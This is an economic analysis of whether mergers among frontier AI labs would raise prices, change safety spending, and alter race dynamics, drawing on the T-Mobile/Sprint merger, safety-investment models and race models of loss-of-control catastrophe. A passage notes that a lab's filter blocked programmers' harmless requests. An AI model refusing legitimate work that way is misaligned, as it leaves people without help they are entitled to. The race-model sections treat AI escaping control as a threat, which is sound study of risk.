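Hazlett and Crandall (2024), in *No 'Cozy Triopoly'*, found that customers had lower rates and better service after T-Mobile bought Sprint. They also looked at investment, market shares and profits, and concluded that consumers had clearly gained. The telecoms consultancy Rewheel disagreed. According to Total Telecom's *US mobile customers harmed by T-Mobile's Sprint purchase, according to report*, Rewheel found that US prices had been falling before the merger and then stopped falling or fell much more slowly, while prices in other countries kept dropping.

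The two findings can both be true, because the lower rates Hazlett and Crandall found don't show what prices would have been without the merger. Rewheel's comparison with other countries addresses that question more directly, but it puts monthly prices in markets with three operators at two to three times those in markets with four, far more than the 16 per cent that Genakos and colleagues estimate. Most of the gap Rewheel finds must have causes other than the number of operators, such as differences in income, geography or what a plan includes.

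The answer also depends on how prices are measured. Rewheel tracks the monthly price of a plan with at least 50 gigabytes of data. The industry group CTIA says the cost of a megabyte fell by 98 per cent between 2012 and 2022, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile blamed for sky-high prices for consumers in the US*. That cost falls whenever people use more data for the same monthly bill, and eight of those ten years came before the merger, so CTIA's figure is weak evidence about the merger's effect.

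The companies' pledge on prices had a time limit. ICLE reports that several senators complained in 2024 that prices had fallen more slowly since the merger and had risen after some of its commitments expired, though ICLE is sceptical of their claim. CircleID argues that T-Mobile now competes less aggressively, contrary to the court's forecast. Three companies that all raise prices may be coordinating or may face the same costs, and the published price comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations.

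The economists who doubted the DISH remedy were right, even if those who expected worse service may have been wrong. In *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, Crandall and Hazlett (2025) found that creating DISH's network had no plausible effect on competition, though they still believe the merger helped consumers. ProMarket (2021) had argued that the Justice Department should have blocked the merger rather than settle.

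Caradonna, Miller and Sheu (2025), in *Mergers, Entry, and Consumer*, model a merger that might attract a new competitor and apply the model to T-Mobile and Sprint. Larger cost savings usually help customers, but they also make the merged company harder to compete with. At some point, a slightly larger saving can keep the new competitor out and leave customers worse off. If two merging AI labs promised both much cheaper models and plenty of room for new rivals, they would have to explain how both could be true.

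### What carries over to AI

The disk drive industry most resembles AI in what a failing company leaves behind. Drive makers' equipment became obsolete within a few quarters, and Igami and Uetake value a closed maker's assets at zero. A buyer mainly gained the knowledge of the failed company's engineers. Frontier models also lose their value quickly, and licence-and-hire deals transfer engineers without a merger, so a rule that counts only mergers would miss many important exits.

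Few companies could afford to rescue a frontier lab, just as few could have used a failing drive maker. But a lab's possible rescuers include cloud companies and chip suppliers as well as rival labs, so blocking a merger of two labs is less likely to lead to a closure than blocking a merger of two drive makers. A supplier that rescued a lab would have more reason to favour it over other labs, though.

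When prices are falling fast, a small loss of innovation can soon cost customers more than the price rise that authorities usually look for. A 16.3 per cent price rise took mobile customers back to the prices of about seven quarters earlier. If AI prices at constant quality halve every year, the same rise would take customers back less than three months. If a merger instead slowed the yearly fall from 50 to 45 per cent, customers would pay 10 per cent more than they otherwise would after one year, 21 per cent more after two and 33 per cent more after three.

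The disk drive plateau probably understates that loss. It is an average for an industry that was heading for decline, and in the industry's early years companies kept investing more as the number of rivals rose beyond three. AI is still growing quickly, which makes it more like those early years. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the whole frontier, a merger between any two of them falls on the steep part of the curve, where the harm is large in every version of the model, but the same merger may fall on the flat part if several followers limit their market power.

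Mobile operators need a licence to use radio spectrum, and governments set the number of licences. That helps the study by Genakos and colleagues, because prices did not determine the number of operators, but it also means that high prices could not attract an unlicensed newcomer. A new AI lab needs no such licence, although it does need scarce compute.

Mobile service was also a mature product, and Genakos and colleagues found that concentration had no significant effect on how many people subscribed. Many businesses are still deciding what to use AI for, so higher prices could also keep some uses from starting, a loss that a study of existing customers' bills would not count.

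The remedy in the T-Mobile case would be even harder to copy. Cell sites and shops stay useful for years after a newcomer takes them over, but a model handed over by two merging labs would soon fall behind the frontier. To replace the lost competitor, the regulator would also have to transfer researchers, who can resign, and guarantee enough compute to train later models. If the compute came from the merged lab, the newcomer would depend on its main rival, as DISH depended on T-Mobile.

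## Who pays for safety: customer demand, trust and what labs spend

A merged lab would probably earn more, but it may not spend much of the extra profit on safety. Mobile operators put only about a fifth of their extra profit from consolidation into their networks. A lab will spend more on safety after a merger only if the spending benefits it more than before. That depends on whether the benefit goes to the lab that pays or spreads across the industry.

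Suppose a serious accident at any lab would make customers distrust all AI models and cost the industry 30 in profit. One lab could prevent it with a safety measure that costs 10. If four labs share the loss equally, each would save 7.5 by preventing the accident, so none will spend 10. If there are only two, each would save 15, so the measure is worth paying for.

Suppose there are four labs and customers can see which is safest. If one lab spends 10 on a safety measure and wins customers worth 12 from its rivals, it comes out 2 ahead. A monopolist has no rivals to win customers from, so it would spend the 10 and get nothing back.

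The table extends both examples to other numbers of labs. The last column assumes that customers worth 16, spread evenly among the labs, would move to the safest one. With four labs, each already has customers worth 4, so the safest can win another 12.

| Equal labs | Gain to the lab from protecting trust in the whole industry | Gain to the lab from winning rivals' customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
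| 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 14 |

Many safety measures benefit the whole industry and also draw customers from rivals. If *V* is the benefit to the whole industry and *S* the value of the customers who would move, one of *N* equal labs gains *S* + (*V* − *S*)/*N* from a measure. A merger therefore strengthens the incentive to spend if *V* is larger than *S* and weakens it if *S* is larger. It is hard to know which is larger in AI. If customers can't tell a careful lab from a careless one, they will blame both for an accident and won't reward the careful lab for avoiding one, which makes *V* large and *S* small.

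Even two labs might not act, because each would rather the other paid. If only one pays, it gains 5 and the other gains 15. Four labs could also get the measure without merging by paying 2.5 each, if antitrust law allowed the agreement.

### The customer on the verge of leaving

A monopolist still has some reason to care about quality, since customers can stop buying. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence found that a monopolist chooses quality to suit the customer on the verge of leaving, whereas the best choice for customers as a group depends on what the average customer would pay.

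Suppose a lab charges all its customers the same price and is considering extra safety tests that would cost $6 per customer. The average customer would pay $12 more for a tested model, but the one closest to leaving would pay only $4 more. The lab can therefore raise its price by only $4 before it starts losing customers. That doesn't cover the $6, so it skips tests that its customers value, on average, at twice their cost.

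In Spence's notation, *P*(*q*, *s*) is the price at which a monopolist lab can sell *q* units of quality *s*. The lab improves quality until *q* × ∂*P*/∂*s* equals the cost of a little more quality. Here ∂*P*/∂*s* is what the last customer would pay for the improvement, so the lab ignores what the other customers would pay.

A monopolist can also spend too much on safety. The customers closest to leaving might be the most cautious ones, such as a bank that is still unsure whether to trust AI with its accounts. If that bank would pay $9 for the tests and the average customer only $3, the monopolist would run them even though they cost more than they are worth to customers as a group.

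A merger would change which customers a lab has to work hardest to keep. Many programmers can switch between Claude and OpenAI's models within the same tool, so Anthropic and OpenAI each have to keep them satisfied. If the two merged, the new company would have less reason to please those programmers and more reason to please customers who might move to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price. Those customers probably care more about cost than about safety, although nobody has measured this.

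### Safety that buyers want and safety that outsiders need

Customers differ in how much safety they ask for. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of people in industry, government and civil society for *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers. Consumers usually know much less than the developer about a model's risks, and some of the harm from their use falls on other people. When a lab uses a model internally, there is no customer to ask for safety, and governments find the risks hard to see.

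A few customers are large enough to make demands. Two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A customer that spends this much can ask for test results and credibly threaten to leave if another lab sells something comparable.

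But customers mostly ask for what protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures. It has little reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to attack a power station, and it may dislike the filter. Some of the programmers whose harmless requests triggered Fable 5's new filter could have switched to a competitor.

Competition can therefore encourage one kind of safety and discourage another. Suppose a misuse filter costs almost nothing to run but drives customers worth 12 to a less strict lab. Each competing lab loses 12 by adopting it, while a monopolist would lose only the customers who gave up on AI or switched to an open-weight model. So a merger might leave buyers with a less reliable product but outsiders with better protection, and a forecast about "safety" that doesn't separate the two could easily be wrong about both.

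CNAS also sees risks in both concentrated and competitive markets, and doesn't claim that either is safer. If one company dominated any step of the supply chain, it might become too big to fail, and the government would have less power over it. If many companies sold strong models, it would be harder to control who had access and to agree on good safety practice.

### A model of safety along the supply chain

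*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the common case in which competing businesses build products on one company's AI model. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how many examples of safe behaviour to collect and train on. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, decides how many examples of its own to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. At every stage the companies maximise their own profit and anticipate what the others will do later. Only the agencies pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

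The key equation gives an agency's cost of selling one unit:

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents. The provider collects *n* examples and the agency collects *k*. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's examples are less relevant to travel bookings. If ρ is 0.5, the provider's 10,000 examples help the agency as much as 100 of its own, but they also help every other agency. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If *b* is 10 and β is 0.5, 100 relevant examples bring the accident cost down to 1 per unit, and 400 bring it down to 0.5.

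An agency adds examples until one more costs as much as it saves. If an example costs λ, and *A* is the profit an agency loses when its unit cost rises by 1, the agency wants a total of

*K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

When β is 1, this is the square root of *bA*/λ. If *K* is 500, the agency collects 200 examples when the provider's data is worth 300, and none when it is worth 600.

Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Those sales raise its own profit but not the industry's. This is the earlier example about winning customers, expressed in algebra.

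The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies, *m*, and how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. *A* is (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise industry profit. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, *A* is twice that value, so if β is 1, each agency wants 41 per cent more safety data than they would choose jointly.

That is not too much from the customers' point of view. Tsoy calculates the level that would maximise combined profits and customer benefits. With the same numbers, the agencies fall about 6 per cent short of it, and with closer competition (γ = 0.8) they exceed it by about 5 per cent. This benchmark leaves out harm that accidents do directly to customers, which Tsoy includes in an appendix.

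In Tsoy's formulas, when agencies merge, each remaining agency sells more and can spread the cost of safety over more sales. With γ still at 0.5 and β at 1, going from four agencies to two raises the safety of each product, measured in examples, by about 14 per cent. But the total data the agencies collect falls by 43 per cent if the provider collects very little.

### Why the provider may invest too little

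The provider pays for all of its safety data but keeps only part of the benefit, because the agencies bargain over the fee. When ρ is 0.5 and the provider has half the bargaining power, a flat subscription leads it to collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. In the example with four agencies, charging by the token, as labs usually do with businesses, reduces this to about a fifth. All the agencies would be better off if they paid the provider to collect more, but separate negotiations don't produce that result.

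The shortfall makes safety more expensive, because every agency collects examples that the provider could have collected once for all of them. It doesn't necessarily make the finished products less safe, since each agency still tops up to *K*.

Tsoy discusses the case of several providers only briefly. Competition among providers gives the agencies a better alternative, which lowers fees. Competition doesn't change the value of another safety example, so the level of safety in the model stays the same. By this reasoning, a merger of two labs would raise prices and leave safety unchanged.

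That conclusion is the least convincing part of the paper. In the extended model, agencies pair up with providers before the providers choose how much to invest, so no lab can attract an agency by being safer. This removes the incentive to win customers through safety, which a merger would weaken. A provider's investment also depends on how many agencies it serves. Two labs that each served half the agencies would each gain half as much from another example as a merged lab serving them all. With ρ at 0.5, the merged lab would collect about four times as much data as either separate lab. Tsoy's result leaves out both effects, which work in opposite directions.

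Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as a developer adds training data. It excludes catastrophes that could bankrupt the lab or harm people who never used its products. It also assumes that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful, so it doesn't account for filters that block legitimate requests.

Within those limits, the model implies that shifting existing legal liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, since the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety investment if more training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost makes AI less profitable, and everyone invests less. A minimum safety standard raises investment if it is stricter than what agencies would choose themselves, but a very strict one could lead agencies to stop using the AI model or the provider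 to leave the market.

### Releasing a model too early or too late

Companies can invest in safety by delaying releases as well as by gathering data. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how competition affects when companies release AI products with uncertain risks. They compare the release timing of competing companies with the timing a single owner of them all would choose to maximise joint profit.

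Competition can make companies release too early when being first brings an advantage. For example, suppose two labs could each release a new model now or spend two months testing it. If both wait, each earns 50. If one releases now and the other waits, the first earns 60 and the other earns 20. If both release now, each earns 40. Each lab earns more by releasing now whatever the other does, so both release untested models and earn 40 each. A single owner of both labs would wait and earn 100 instead of 80.

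This race is more likely when the companies' technologies are more alike, according to Choi and colleagues. It can also harm people outside the companies. Competitors may release too soon even where a single owner would choose the best time for society.

Competition can also delay releases too long, because companies may prefer to learn from a rival's mistakes. Suppose a new kind of AI agent would be worth 30 to each of two labs once somebody had shown it was safe, and that the first lab to sell it would pay 40 for accidents and repairs. Neither lab wants to go first, since it would lose 10. A company that owned both labs would earn 60 and pay the 40 only once, so it would release the product and customers would get it sooner.

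Which problem is more likely in AI depends on how much being first is worth. Models lose their lead so quickly that two months of testing can use up much of the time in which they earn the most, which makes the race more likely. The wait-and-see problem seems more likely for products whose accidents would be expensive and public, such as agents that can move money.

A merger would remove both problems between the merging labs, but not between them and the remaining labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they would still be competing with Google.

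### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent.

Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, out of $8.95 billion for all compute. Applying the 6 per cent to that $5.93 billion gives about $360 million, or 4 per cent of all compute spending and 2 per cent of revenue. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one week in July to the previous six months, and the 6 per cent and the $5.93 billion may not cover the same categories of compute. It also leaves out salaries and the cost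 of delays.

Compute probably limits safety spending more than money does. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the filing. In the first half, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on the compute to serve customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar. As long as customers want more than Anthropic can supply, moving a dollar of compute from customers to safety research could cost it several dollars in sales. Taking the compute from other research would cost less, but Anthropic might then fall behind its competitors.

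The cost of delay is harder to estimate. The Indian Express reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns. If this delayed the model's sale by a month, the lost profit might well exceed what Anthropic spent on safety compute in the half-year.

The filing also gives financial reasons for Anthropic to invest in safety. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody discovers until after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain it at considerable expense. It lost sales this way when the government suspended Fable 5. But Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too fast for it to test and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

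Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to spend more than profit alone would justify. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". According to Anthropic's filing, a separate trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

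Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has reason to understate both, so Anthropic may be more willing than the filing suggests. As he reads it, the filing commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, but not to slowing its development unless the rest of the industry does too. That matches the trust example, in which one of several labs pays the full cost of a measure and its rivals get most of the benefit.

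### OpenAI's pledge and the safety ratings

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety spending. It pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team set up to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of what OpenAI would own later. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two.

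OpenAI didn't deliver even that, according to people who knew the team's work. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left.

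OpenAI made the pledge when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and abandoned it as competitors caught up. That fits the idea that competition reduces safety spending. But in between, in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's support, and reinstated him within days. The team might have lost its compute after that dispute even if OpenAI had kept its lead.

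In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of independent experts to grade seven AI developers on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D each, and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek an F each. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Five of the seven are also in Menlo Ventures' survey of business customers from the same summer, and they rank in the same order by share of use as by safety grade. Business customers may be rewarding safer labs, which would support the example in which safety wins customers. But the labs with the most business revenue can also afford the most safety work, and companies that sell to cautious buyers publish more about their precautions, which raises their grades. Data on five companies at one date aren't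 enough to separate these explanations.

### Why the record can't yet show the effect of market structure

Measuring the effect of consolidation on safety would require comparable figures from labs that faced different numbers of competitors, like the mobile operators that Genakos and colleagues compared. The frontier labs sell in much the same market, so they all face roughly the same competition at any one time. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI in 2026 can show how the two companies differ, but not how either would behave with fewer rivals.

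Comparing the same lab in different years doesn't solve this. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of strong labs changed, but so did the models' abilities, government policy, the labs' revenue and the price of compute. More capable models need more safety work whoever sells them, so safety spending could rise along with competition without competition being the cause.

The labs don't count the same things either. One lab might count work on making a model follow instructions as safety, while another treats it as ordinary product development. Reclassifying such work could double a lab's reported safety share. Anthropic's 6 per cent covers one week under its own definition, and OpenAI's 20 per cent was a promise, so neither can be used to track a safety budget from year to year.

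Economists would also need a measure of results. Many hospitals report how many of their patients die, so economists can compare deaths before and after a merger, but labs have no agreed measure of the harm their models cause.

Comparing different uses of AI might eventually provide the missing variation. Demirer and colleagues found that sales are much more concentrated in some uses than in others, so economists could check whether labs make models more reliable where they face closer competition. That could work for errors customers notice, such as faulty code or wrong medical advice, but it would work much less well for protection against misuse, because a lab usually trains one model for all its customers and applies most of the same safeguards to every use.

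## Models of racing labs: how risk changes with the number of competitors

Economists use race models to study how the number of competitors affects safety, because the labs' own record doesn't yet show it. In a race model, several developers compete for a large prize, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The models mostly leave out customers, who might reward a careful lab. The harm they consider is usually a catastrophe that affects every developer and many other people.

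Several leading labs have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers use race models to study whether having fewer rivals would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety.

### The original race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced a model that later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

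A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. These two effects are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, is 1 − μ/(*en*).

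With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, but a shortcut still improves its chances of winning as much as before. If μ and *e* are both 1, a single team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula contains only their product. Halving enmity among four teams lowers the risk from 75 to 50 per cent, as merging them into two would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to study a pledge by every team to donate part of the prize to good causes. If the winner gives away half and the teams value the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity halves. If they value donations 60 per cent as highly, the risk with four teams falls only to 60 per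 cent. The pledge works only if the teams trust the winner to pay, and a company that has won such a race might be hard to hold to its promise.

Results change when the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk is 90 per cent. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. But a merger of the second and third teams can raise the risk, even though it also leaves fewer teams. If their combined capability reaches 0.85, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95 per cent.

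Armstrong and colleagues found another exception. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still advise encouraging groups to merge, because they think splitting teams would help only in very specific situations.

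In this kind of model, the race ends when one lab wins, and only the winner's safety matters. That describes the market since 2023 poorly, because leads have lasted only months. Such a model would fit better if the first lab to reach some capability could use its own AI systems to pull permanently ahead.

### Why two rivals could be the worst number

A merger can also raise the risk without changing who leads. In the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how much power to give its technology. More power improves the player's chance of winning, but power above some unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends on the most powerful technology anyone builds. A single developer chooses a safer level than competitors do. Two rivals are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness.

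Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because, in their model, a team suffers from its own shortcut only if it wins. In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than the rest adds to a risk that it bears in full, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a little extra power also improves its chance of winning by less.

Suppose each player's payoff is −1 from a catastrophe, 0 from losing the contest and *w* from winning. In Polborn's formula, the pressure on a player to go a little further is proportional to (*N* − 1)*w*/(*N*(*N* + *w*)), where *N* is the number of players. If *w* is 0.1, the pressure is 0.024 with two players, 0.022 with three and 0.018 with four, so a merger from three to two increases it. If *w* is 3, the pressure is 0.30 with two players and 0.33 with three, so the same merger reduces it. The effect of the merger reverses at *w* = 1, so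 the pressure is highest with two players only if they think a catastrophe is at least as bad as winning is good.

Polborn also finds that the player who values winning most sets the pace for everyone, since the others gain nothing by holding back while one player keeps racing. A merger that put the most reckless lab under more careful management could therefore reduce the risk regardless of how many labs were competing, while one that put a careful lab under the most reckless lab's management would leave the risk unchanged.

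The level of risk also determines which of the two release problems described by Choi and colleagues is likely. Rivals tend to release too early at moderate risk and to wait for each other at higher risk. At very high risk nobody releases early, whether the companies compete or have a single owner.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), fragmentation does raise the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe once built but delays its arrival.

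When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Suppose the industry has 120 units of compute. Two firms with 60 units each might put half into speed, which leaves 60 for safety. Four firms with 30 units each, under more competitive pressure, might put two-thirds into speed, which leaves 40 for safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

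Once there are more than a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose a safe AGI would earn the winner 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 150, and the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent. The winner can expect 50 − 75 = −25, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −75, so it joins the race. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in developing AI, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

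More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can spend on both speed and safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A new funding round or a cheap supply of chips could therefore lower the risk in a market of two labs and raise it in a market of eight. Dziuda concludes that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, instead of simply restricting compute.

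According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments but not all. It reduces the share of resources that goes to speed, which makes AGI safer but delays its benefits. The argument for consolidation is strongest when there are enough firms that they race to build something they expect to hurt them. The number of firms at which this happens depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be. Informed people differ widely on both, so nobody can say with confidence whether today's handful of leading labs is above or below that number.

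### A race with numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among identical labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses the share of its compute that goes to research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers. If the research share is 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months.

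The danger that a lab loses control of its AI depends on how capable the AI is and how fast its capability is rising, and safety knowledge reduces it. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. A slower lab therefore reaches the dangerous stages with more knowledge, but it also spends longer at each one. Gan's *V* is the net benefit of one more month of delay, measured as the fall in cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At the 50 per cent research share, *V* is 0.083, so a month's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

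Every lab loses everything if any lab causes a catastrophe. If no lab does, one of them wins a commercial prize on top of the value that each keeps. In equilibrium,

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its reward. Gan uses 0.25 per cent a month.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
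- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, which is one half with three labs.

The formula comes from comparing what one of *N* labs risks and gains by arriving a month sooner. The lab's own research causes only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the month adds *V*/*N* to the danger. The lab gains *r* because its reward comes earlier, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its odds of winning improve. It stops speeding up when the added danger equals the total gain, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the formula.

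The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay must meet before a racing lab will accept it. With three labs, *Nr* is 0.75 per cent and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 per cent, for a total of 8.25 per cent. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab would gain or lose ground by slowing down and the labs would together bear all of the danger, so the threshold would be *r* alone, or 0.25 per cent. A lone lab would face the same threshold, because the formula reduces to *V* = *r* when *N* is 1.

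| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Five labs | 12.5 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

In the model, going from five labs to four doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, because the labs already put all the compute they can into research in both cases. Going from four to three lowers it by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. In the disk drive simulations, customers also lost most from the last two steps. If both models were right about AI, the mergers that improved safety most would also do the most damage to prices and innovation.

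### Scenario numbers and where they break down

These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan took the 75 per cent for three racing labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put 50 per cent of their compute into research. The three-lab row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show what the model implies if that assumption holds.

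Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe for three racing labs. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent. Slower development could therefore reduce that probability by at most about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. With the same prize, going from three labs to two would lower the hurdle to about 1.1 per cent.

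A lab races partly to win the prize and partly because it bears only a fraction of the danger it creates. In the main case, Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule if he removes it before the other motive, but only 39 per cent if he removes it after. The average is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case. The two motives multiply each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

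The calibration fails if the probability at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. No value of κ then makes labs choose a 50 per cent research share, because impatience and shared danger alone would push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, which are below that limit, but the surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff as the model does.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so hurrying through the period avoids more risk. If κ stays at its main value and the period lasts a year or less, three labs put 95 per cent of their compute into research.

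The result depends most on whether time makes AI safer. If safety research taught the labs nothing, *V* would be negative at every speed, because slowing down would only expose a lab to danger for longer. Neither a common rule nor fewer labs would then lead anyone to slow down.

### Removing a rival and merging with one

The two-lab row is not a forecast for a merger. In Gan's model, each lab's compute stays the same when *N* changes, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's compute, as if a lab had closed and nobody had taken over its data centres. In a merger, the new company would own both labs' compute.

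In the model, pooling compute would make little difference to speed as long as the labs were below the 95 per cent limit. The merged lab could match the two-lab pace by putting 5.5 per cent of its larger stock into research instead of 11 per cent. This result holds only because compute that serves customers earns nothing in Gan's calculation, so the lab has no financial reason to save compute or use it. Real labs give up revenue when they move compute into research. With twice the compute, a lab gives up less for the same progress and might go faster. If it kept its research share at 11 per cent, it would finish in about 23 months instead of 28 under Gan's formula for arrival dates.

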